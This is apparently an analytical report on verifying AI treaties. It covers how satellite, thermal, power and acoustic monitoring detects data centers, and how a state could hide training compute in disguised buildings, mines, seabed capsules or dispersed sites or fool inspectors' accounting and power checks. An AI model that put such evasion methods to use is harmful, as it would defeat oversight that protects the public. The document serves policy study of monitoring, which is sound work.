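Cameras on aircraft and drones can capture details of a few centimeters and photograph a building from the side. They were useful at the Vineland data center campus in the United States, where the first 50-megawatt hall had a reported startup date of October 2025. *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, a report by the construction-monitoring company SynMax, describes a drone flight there on March 9, 2026. The hall looked finished and all its rooftop cooling was in place, but thermal images indicated that it was not operating. A foreign government would have needed permission for such a flight or would have had to make it secretly.

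Electricity records also show whether a site is running. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's consumption stays nearly flat. But the records belong to the host's utilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other customers have the same pattern. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants run day and night, as do cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. An operator with its own power plant might not appear in the grid's records.

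Intercepted network traffic is unlikely to help much. During a training run, the chips constantly exchange updates to the model over cables inside the facility. Traffic on the outside network, such as data downloads, is light and irregular, and the operator can cut it off. Sensors that pick up vibration from pumps and fans might confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but somebody has to place them close by.

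Baker and colleagues expect satellite and aerial images to work best when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest collecting news reports, social media posts and documents from the companies that supply data centers. A host that controls its press and companies can restrict much of this material too.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI usually starts with a rumor or a document before turning to satellite images. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. American permits often contain further details. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the operator normally has to apply for an air quality permit, and the application may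 give the number and size of the generators.

To estimate how much power the computers can use, Epoch counts the cooling units and measures their fans. It then applies a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

$$P = \frac{n \times c}{k}$$

Here *P* is the power available to the computing equipment, *n* the number of cooling units, *c* the heat each can remove, and *k* a correction for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit stated how much water the towers could handle, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual method.

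The match is not always so close, because the same equipment can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model to fit some of these cases, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

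Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and their model returned an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because they already knew roughly how much power an American data center of that size could use.

Some data centers have no external cooling units to count. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known AI data center by power, at 1,037 megawatts. It cools its chips with outside air and, according to Epoch AI, has no external cooling infrastructure. The largest site in the catalog therefore lacks the main visual clue, although its buildings are too big to overlook. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each rack.

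Turning power into a number of chips requires a further guess about which chips are inside:

$$N = \frac{P}{w \times s}$$

In this formula *w* is the power of one chip and *s* accounts for the power used by the rest of the server and the network. With chips of 1,000 watts and Epoch's usual *s* of 1.74, a site with 100 megawatts for computing would hold about 57,000 chips. Epoch generally infers the type of chip from what the owner is known to have bought, and the type affects the estimate of computing capacity. New Carlisle, for example, uses more power than xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, but Epoch credits it with about a quarter less capacity because Amazon's chips do less work per watt.

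The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about power consumption or the number and type of chips. Epoch's results are fairly strong evidence against the claim about power. But its chip estimates still depend on knowing who owns the site and what that owner buys, and a secretive government would try to conceal both.

Epoch's catalog is also far from complete. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's estimate that in November 2025 the catalog covered 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten express this as 15 percent of 20.2 million chips. By November 6, 2026, Epoch put the catalog's coverage at 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Later that month, the catalog contained 96 sites.

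These percentages don't measure how much a determined search could find, because Epoch never searched for much of the missing capacity. It looks for the largest sites, mostly ones that began operating in 2024 or later, and most of the sites it lists are American. Epoch warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's AI computing.

### Ajman and Memphis

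The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check what companies had said about two large sites. On October 15, 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth.

Khazna then said on April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that the builders had not finished the foundations. Later images show thin metal supports, but these were only nearing completion in August, when bare foundation was still visible at the eastern end. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." Khazna had first promised that the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April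 it said that it would complete an initial phase in December 2026. The original 15-month schedule was ambitious, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

In Memphis, xAI was running its Colossus data center partly on gas turbines. It was offered permits for 15 of them in 2024, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The federation calls this a clear violation. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October 19 shows 12.

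The photographs that exposed the extra turbines came from an airplane flight arranged to take them. The federation says a satellite could also have counted the turbines, which is probably right, since one did in October. But the people who organized the flight had a reason to look at that site and could fly over it freely.

The federation also used the images to estimate the site's power supply. The local utility had published plans for a 150-megawatt substation, so when a third substation of about the same size appeared in the images, it seemed reasonable to assume that this one could supply about as much. The utility's announcement matched the estimate, but the estimate had started from a number that the utility chose to publish.

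Both companies had announced their sites. Khazna also had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a government breaking a treaty would want to hide its progress. The images could expose either kind of false statement once analysts knew where to look. The federation considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centers at unknown locations, even very large ones, because they can look too much like other buildings.

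### How the signs fade as the facility shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data center must be to look like any other building. They compare the two mainly by their cooling.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. It needs tall cooling towers on the ground or a large water-chilling plant to remove its 10 megawatts of heat. Such equipment is economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so it is usually found at much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers next to a small building is therefore suspicious.

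It would not be conclusive, though, because the United States has several million commercial buildings, and even 3 percent of the smaller ones comes to more than 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that many of these have compact rooftop units, which look different from the tall arrays that a 10-megawatt facility needs. That would reduce the number of suspected buildings, but they don't estimate by how much.

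A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that also stand outside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A data center with 100 needs only a few ordinary air-conditioning units, of a kind that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have. There are also more legitimate data centers at smaller sizes, so an analyst has more places to rule out.

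| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers worldwide above this power | Chance of detection without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large plant, as at 10,000 or bigger | No estimate | Good | Uncertain, but such a site is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly good | Uncertain |
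| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much lower | Lower still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | Practically none from images | Practically none from images |

The counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim. It probably missed many corporate and Chinese facilities, so the true counts are higher.

Documents and informants are also less useful for finding small data centers, which employ fewer people and attract less press attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the task in an AI treaty most likely to become impossible as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. They expect that amount to fall because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

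Their estimates for concealed sites are much rougher than their other estimates. They say that if the host actively hides a facility, nobody can fully rule out an undetected site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Underground halls, underwater containers and training runs spread over many small buildings would each remove some of the signs described here.

### Where the 10-megawatt figure comes from

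The claim that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts rests on one piece of open research, a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed every one below. The sample had only four below that size, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

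The sample contained four facilities below 10 megawatts and none between 3.2 and 10. The classifier could start to fail anywhere in that gap, and 10 is a convenient round number. The failure point may also vary with the type of cooling, but four cases are too few to show whether it does.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger facilities in the sample, and a perfect score means little without it. If there were 30, for example, a classifier that misses one large data center in ten would still have found them all about 4 percent of the time, since

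$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. In a search of a whole country, these errors could matter more than the misses. If the classifier wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to check each one by other means.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They think it shows that detection at this size is possible, but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they have made public. But analysts who use public sources are more cautious. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may not have clear visual signs. For now,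 10 megawatts looks like a plausible guess at the smallest detectable size for an ordinary facility that nobody has tried to hide, but treaty drafters shouldn't treat it as a measured threshold.

### What a known site still conceals

Google's data center in Omaha is about as well documented from outside as a data center can be. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that it has 237 megawatts of power for computing and 199,000 H100-equivalents. The same page lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user, but marks this as "speculative". AI developers often rent computing from the companies that own the buildings, and Epoch says they often keep the arrangements for a particular site secret.

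Knowing a data center's capacity is also not enough to tell how much it is used, or for what. Epoch says data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of the power they are built for, because of maintenance and idle time. Optical images show the cooling fans but not how fast they turn. A thermal image can help distinguish a busy hall from an empty one, as at Vineland, but not a training run from a chatbot with many users.

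An estimate of capacity does set an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done, but the limit is too high to be much use. Koopmanschap and Barten list two draft agreements that would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch counts one H100-equivalent as $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, so at full speed the Omaha site could reach the higher limit in

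$$\frac{10^{25}}{199{,}000 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 25{,}400 \text{ seconds}$$

or about seven hours. At 40 percent of that speed it would need less than 18. An operator could complete a forbidden run over a weekend and go back to serving customers on Monday, and the cooling towers would look the same throughout.

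## How much AI computing could a state conceal from remote monitoring?

A government trying to train a forbidden model in secret could use a fraction of the chips at Google's Omaha site and run them for months. How much computing it could conceal therefore depends on how long it is willing to wait and on how large a facility can be without satellites identifying it.

### Fewer chips and longer runs

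An H100's top speed is about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second with the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly use for training. Suppose it reaches 40 percent of that in practice, or $4 \times 10^{14}$. (The Omaha calculation assumed twice the speed, because Epoch AI's unit is based on 8-bit numbers.) The time in days that *N* chips need for a run of *C* FLOP is then

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400}$$

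| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time for $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time for $10^{25}$ FLOP | Time for $10^{26}$ FLOP | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | A very large plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | Chillers like a hospital's |
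| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | Ordinary air conditioning |

If a treaty prohibited runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, a cheating state that wanted results within a year would need about 8,000 chips, close to the number at which a data center starts to look unusual from above. With a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, about 80 chips would be enough, and they would fit in a shipping container. The size of the facility that monitors have to find shrinks in proportion to the limit.

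The draft agreements set very different limits on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would prohibit only runs above $10^{27}$ FLOP, which 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach. The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, prohibits runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen chips, the largest group it would leave unmonitored, would need about five years to reach that limit, so the margin for new training runs is wide. The margin is smaller for further training of an existing model, which the draft limits to $10^{23}$ FLOP, because sixteen chips could reach that in six months.

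These times assume that the chips never stop, so a cheating state would need longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The table also leaves out trial runs, failed attempts, and the computing needed to use the model afterward. A state that trains a model on 1,000 hidden chips can run it only on those chips, unless it moves the model to a declared site and risks discovery there.

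Other omissions favor a cheating state. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same capacity fits in a smaller building. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve training times. A state might also start from a model someone else has published and skip most of the work.

### Factories and mines

An ordinary industrial building is probably the cheapest disguise. Equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody wonders why people go in and out, as James Teague and two colleagues point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

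Cooling towers reveal a 10,000-chip facility mainly because they are unusual beside such a small building. A state could put the chips in a large building, where cooling towers are common. In a building of 18,500 square meters, the chips would take up only about a ninth of the floor. A state hiding 1,000 chips would have even more buildings to choose from. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the central chillers that a facility of that size would use already serve 19 percent of American commercial floor space.

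A paper mill or chemical plant would also account for heavy electricity use through the night. If a mill's electricity use doubled while its paper output stayed the same, the utility and the mill's customers might notice, but a satellite would not detect the change.

A state could hide AI computers underground in an existing mine or a newly dug hall, supply the site from its own power plant and pass off the construction as mining. This would take less digging than concealing a nuclear test. A 2,000-square-meter hall with a five-meter ceiling has a volume of 10,000 cubic meters, less than a third of the cavity that Kitov calculates is needed to muffle a one-kiloton explosion. Access tunnels and cooling equipment would require more space, though an old mine might need little new digging.

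The heat still has to come out, through ventilation shafts or into water. A thermal satellite might detect a warm shaft, but working mines blow out warm air too. The images of the Isfahan tunnels in Iran suggest that analysts might find a site's entrance and count the trucks without learning what was inside.

Teague and colleagues think that disguised and underground sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once they are running, but that construction is so much easier to hide on land that this probably offsets the disadvantage. They give no detection ranges for land sites, so this is only an informed judgment.

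### Capsules on the seabed

An underwater data center consists of sealed capsules on the seabed. Seawater cools them, and a cable to shore carries power and data. The underwater data centers built so far are small. Microsoft kept a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan at a depth of about 35 meters.

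Teague and colleagues examine a much larger case, a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. Servers and network equipment would bring the total to about 150, and denser chips could raise it to 200. (At 150 megawatts, each chip accounts for 1.5 kilowatts rather than the one kilowatt in the table above, so a 10-megawatt site would hold about 6,700 chips rather than 10,000.) The state would need 75 to 100 underwater capsules of two megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. No capsule that powerful has been independently verified, but submarine cables already carry several times the necessary electricity.

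Repairs are a bigger problem. In a large cluster, technicians constantly replug cables and clean optical connectors. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, Meta's record implies that a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. In a sealed capsule, a broken part stays out of service until a ship lifts the capsule. The servers in Microsoft's capsule failed only an eighth as often as comparable ones on land, partly because the capsule was full of dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to knock anything loose. But nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in the optical links. A state could install many spare links and chips, but this would be very expensive and involve long delays.

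Finding a working cluster would also be hard. Satellites can measure the temperature of the sea surface, and Teague and colleagues estimate how much the cluster would raise it:

$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{c \times v \times w \times h}$$

Here *P* is the heat released, *c* the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree, *v* the speed of the current, *w* the width of the cluster and *h* the depth of water that the heat mixes into. They chose values that make detection easy, with 200 megawatts packed into a strip 100 meters wide and mixing into only 10 meters of water:

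$$\frac{2 \times 10^8}{4 \times 10^6 \times 0.17 \times 100 \times 10} \approx 0.3\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

Thermal detection is unlikely on an open coast because sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees, even in fairly stable waters, and coastal currents usually run faster than 0.17 meters per second. In a calm lake the water could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, so a careful builder would avoid the sheltered places where construction looks easiest to hide. Researchers once used satellites to follow warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but the plant was rated at about 5,900 megawatts and released the water at the surface.

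Sound works a little better. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could detect the cluster from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away. The US Navy's fixed microphones can detect quiet sources at hundreds of kilometers, but they depend on a deep ocean layer that traps sound, and the capsules would lie in shallow water. A state's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so someone would probably have to place the microphones inside it, secretly or with the host's permission.

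Even then, the hum would prove little, because ships, pumping stations and wind farms make the same sound. The paper's estimate for the whole cluster is 127 to 147 decibels, compared with about 156 for a single offshore wind turbine. A state that put its capsules next to a wind farm could attribute both the noise and the cable to the wind farm. An underwater drone with sonar could image the capsules, but an alert host might detect it. Teague and colleagues think a treaty would have to expressly authorize such surveys.

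Construction is the most visible stage. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which suggests that few shipyards could make the hulls. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of these can handle heavy power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find those that switch their transmitters off. Later repairs would repeatedly bring ships back to the same spot. But a state that laid the cable before the treaty began, or as part of another offshore project, might avoid attention during construction.

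Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could do all this, but only if it cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed. The case they consider is also very large. A thousand chips would fit in a single capsule and, at Meta's rate, would be interrupted only once every two days. Working at this smaller scale would remove many of the difficulties, but a state with so few chips could hide them in an ordinary building.

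### Training across many small sites

A state could also divide one training run between sites that each look ordinary. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Each would draw 5 to 7.5 megawatts, below the size at which satellite detection is known to work well. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips in total and could reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in 29 days if they lost no efficiency.

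Chips linked by a slow connection would lose some of their computing time. In a normal training run, chips combine their changes to the model after every step, and a step may take only seconds. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, a full set of changes is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. If each step took ten seconds of computing, the chips would spend more than nine-tenths of their time waiting.

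Distributed training methods avoid most of this by letting each site work on its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. If the sites exchanged changes every three hours, sending them would take up only about 1.5 percent of the time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the run may need more computing to produce an equally good model. How much more depends on the method, the size of the model and the number of sites. If the computing needed doubled, the 20 sites would take 58 days instead of 29. A patient government could easily accept that delay for the sake of secrecy, even if the same loss of efficiency would ruin a commercial developer.

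Unlike a single data center, the sites have to send data to one another. Their traffic would be encrypted, but large transfers at regular intervals between unremarkable buildings might still look strange to someone watching the network. If all the sites were in one country, a foreign government would have to break into that country's network to see the transfers.

Dispersal also increases the number of places where something can go wrong. Suppose a state used 100 sites, each with a 1 percent chance of exposure and each independent of the others. The chance that at least one came to light would be

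$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and investigators could then follow its payments and connections to the rest. In reality the risks would not be independent, because one defector might know about every site. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody records to remain useful even when developers spread training over fairly small clusters. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion and would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centers.

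### Employees, suppliers and intercepted messages

An intelligence agency could start with the people who know how to train large models rather than with buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends identifying the people and organizations most likely to take part in forbidden research, then using informants and intercepted communications to track their work. Agencies have used the same approach against secret weapons programs. They could also interview researchers and people close to them, and search financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals. If several well-known specialists stopped publishing and moved to the same provincial town, that would be worth investigating.

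The paper also proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to represent a secret project to catch researchers willing to join or chip owners willing to rent or sell it chips. A government could do this at home to enforce the agreement on its own companies. In another country it would be espionage, and it would probably fail against a project run by the host government.

Another proposal is for world leaders to declare publicly that joining a secret project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders. A leader secretly running such a project could make the same declaration. Still, the declaration would give an engineer grounds to refuse and might make a whistleblower feel less like a traitor.

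Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work, and cite strong precedents. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also finds that AI research looks harder to detect than earlier weapons programs. Chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. Tips may also come too late, since a thousand chips can reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 29 days. A tip that took two months to reach a foreign government might prove a violation but couldn't prevent it.

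Suppliers may be a better source of information than employees, because some of them are outside the host's control. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips. A foreign company that sells chillers or transformers keeps its own sales records, and its staff don't have to fear the host's police. But a state with a large electrical industry could buy this equipment at home. Building permits help reveal data centers built by private companies, but a government that wants to hide a site can withhold the permits or issue false ones.

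Sales records can also limit how many chips could be missing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is very high, because a million chips could reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in three days if each matched an H100.

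### How far a hidden project could get under Plan A

*AI 2040*, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, considers what a state could achieve with chips that monitors miss. Its Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China to control new chips jointly, locate existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can audit. The group presents this plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

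Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarizes the estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group believes that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in giant data centers and chip companies' customer records would lead to others. It then assumes the worst case, in which China hides the remaining 1.5 percent and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this project would need more than ten years to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that China gains a decisive advantage.

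Even 1.5 percent is a significant amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.5 percent of them would give it a concealed stock of 30,000, enough to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in about three months. The same share would probably be much more computing power by the late 2020s, when the scenario's agreement begins.

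So a project of the size that Plan A tolerates could violate several of the draft treaties within months. The group is less worried because it compares the hidden project with the monitored ones, which would have far more chips and would keep advancing. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, also report that a project with smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a treaty that froze AI development, because the monitored projects would no longer be advancing. Even Plan A includes a long pause from the mid-2030s, which is one reason it aims to finish its work before the hidden chips can matter.

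The estimate also depends on how efficiently a small project could use its chips. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a way to create superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant clusters of little use. Others replied that Plan A includes serious efforts to slow such research, and that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing. If that figure is much too high, the ten-year margin could also be an overestimate.

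Another participant pointed out that secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because even if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could still run it without the other finding out.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change its policy requires. He cites the group's own estimate that the agreement would have a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. On these figures, the agreement could easily fail before the hidden project caught up. Alexander also ranks collapse as a greater danger than hidden chips. The numbers may have changed since July. Timewell, a Japanese website, found that the group was still updating the scenario's supplements in late September.

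### Compared with a muffled nuclear test

A government that muffles a nuclear test usually has to keep the explosion small, because the cavity it must dig grows in proportion to the yield. An AI developer hiding a facility has to limit the number of chips, because more chips need more power and cooling. But the developer can make up for having fewer chips by running them longer, since 1,000 chips can do in 290 days what 10,000 do in 29. A weapon designer can't learn from ten explosions of 100 tonnes what one explosion of a kiloton would show.

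A ten-month training run risks exposure for much longer than a nuclear test, which is over in an instant. Employees have more time to talk, and analysts have more time to notice something odd. Once the run ends, though, the developer is in a better position than the tester. Xenon from a nuclear test can leak through the rock for weeks, while the developer can copy the finished AI model to a few disks and then dismantle the site.

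A bomb designer needs about the same yield for a given experiment as in 1996, but an AI developer needs less and less computing for a given result. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better chips and training methods to let the same computing fit into smaller and more scattered facilities, though they don't estimate how fast this will happen. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in a little over three years and 100 in less than seven. Alexander expects that once university-grade hardware is enough, two governments that don't trust each other will no longer be able to make a reliable deal.

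Better instruments have helped monitor nuclear tests, and better satellites could help find AI data centers. But satellites would help less with a site of 100 chips, which has only a few air conditioners outside to photograph.

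## What can be verified only with access to the data center?

A state may be able to hide 100 chips completely, but most AI chips are in large data centers that satellites can find. A government that wanted to break an agreement might use those instead of hidden chips. At Google's Omaha site, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP could finish within 18 hours without any outward sign. A verifier needs records, instruments or people inside the building to learn what the chips were doing.

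### Checking a declared training run

Many proposals rely on compute accounting, in which the operator of a data center has to explain how its chips were used. Inspectors count the chips, multiply by the hours in the period and subtract the chip-hours they have verified. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. At a site like Omaha, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 0.2 percent of a year, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99.8 percent of the chips' time to rule one out.

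To have a training run verified, the operator first declares the model's design, training data, code, chips and dates. During the run, the operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, as developers do anyway in case of a crash. These copies divide the run into segments. The operator gives the verifier a hash of each copy and each batch of data.

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The verifier can learn almost nothing about the model from the hash, but can use it later to check whether the operator has altered the records.

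Once it has the hashes, the verifier picks some segments at random. For each one, the operator loads the saved model, the data and the code into a separate cluster that both sides trust. This cluster confirms that the files match their hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the next saved copy of the model. If the chips spent those hours on something else, the operator would have had to invent that next copy, and it should fail the comparison.

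Scher and Thiergart credit the idea of re-running part of the work to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, whose design had the chips log their own activity. Later researchers have tried to avoid trusting the chips by collecting the evidence with separate devices. Baker and colleagues also extended the method from training to large-scale use of finished models and outlined tests for code and data written to fool the re-run.

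Comparing the results is hard because chips round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. For an exact match, the trusted cluster would have to reproduce the operator's software, down to the math libraries and the order in which chips combine their results. Some of that software belongs to chip makers who don't publish it, and an update can change the outcome. The verifier could accept approximate matches instead, but an operator could exploit the tolerance.

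An operator could also report its calculations truthfully but overstate how long they took. If a declared run needed 80 percent of the chips' time and the operator reported 100 percent, every segment would still pass the re-run, and the chips would be free for other work a fifth of the time. So the verifier also needs to know how fast the declared work should run. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

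### Random samples

The verifier doesn't need to re-run everything. If a fraction *q* of the segments is false, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), 0.1 percent of an operator's records are false. Checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record, whether the operator keeps a million records or a billion.

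The verifier needs more checks to catch smaller violations. A secret run of $10^{25}$ FLOP at a site like Omaha would falsify about 0.2 percent of a year's segments, if the segments were equally long. About 1,500 checks would then give a 95 percent chance of catching it. If each segment covered one minute of the whole site's work, the trusted cluster would have to repeat about 0.3 percent of the year's computing. With a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, as in the strictest draft agreement, the verifier would need ten times as many checks.

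This is a much better position than that of the American inspectors under New START, who could look at ten missiles a year. But the formula applies only to records that exist. If the operator leaves a weekend out of its reports, the verifier has nothing from that weekend to sample and needs another way to detect that the chips were busy.

### Network taps

Cankaya and colleagues propose to record everything that enters or leaves a data center. Optical splitters would send a copy of the light in each outside cable to a device that hashes the data. The operator would store the data, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. The verifier could later demand that the operator submit any of the stored data for checking in a secure facility.

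The operator would receive a copy of every message to the verifier, so it could confirm that only hashes were leaving. The device would also rewrite parts of the traffic in which the operator could hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues want it to work at sites with 100,000 chips or more. They have published a design but not a working device, and they estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

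A tap on the outside cables would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network. It would not stop the training run itself, and an employee could still carry the finished model out on a few disks. The proposal therefore assumes that somebody guards the building.

Taps on the cables between the chips could capture evidence of the computation itself, but those cables carry far more data. Cankaya says in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it is unresolved whether the light would need amplifying after a splitter diverts part of it. He also questions whether factories could make enough of the hardware in time, and calls for pilots, starting with data centers that only run finished models.

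Scher and Thiergart favor using the network more crudely, to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. They could still run a model that answers questions, because text contains little data, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. The host would have to let inspectors check the wiring, but wouldn't have to show them the code.

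The limit would have to be strict because some training methods let sites exchange results only occasionally. Sending 200 gigabytes of changes every three hours takes less than 19 megabytes a second, so a connection too slow for ordinary training could still be fast enough.

### What power readings show

A power meter could show that chips were busy when the operator said they were idle. Estimating how much they computed is harder, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls.

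Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a perfect meter could miss. Suppose the operator declares *D* operations. The verifier has to allow for the possibility that they used a lot of energy, while the operator may have run them cheaply and spent the difference on hidden work. The hidden operations *H* can then reach

$$H = \frac{(e_{\text{high}} - e_{\text{low}}) \times D + S}{e_{\text{hidden}}}$$

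Here $e_{\text{high}}$ and $e_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy that a declared operation could use, *S* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and $e_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

On Nvidia A100 chips, hidden work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. This figure is an upper limit that an operator might not be able to reach, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity while using the same energy as honest work. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence of how much computing took place.

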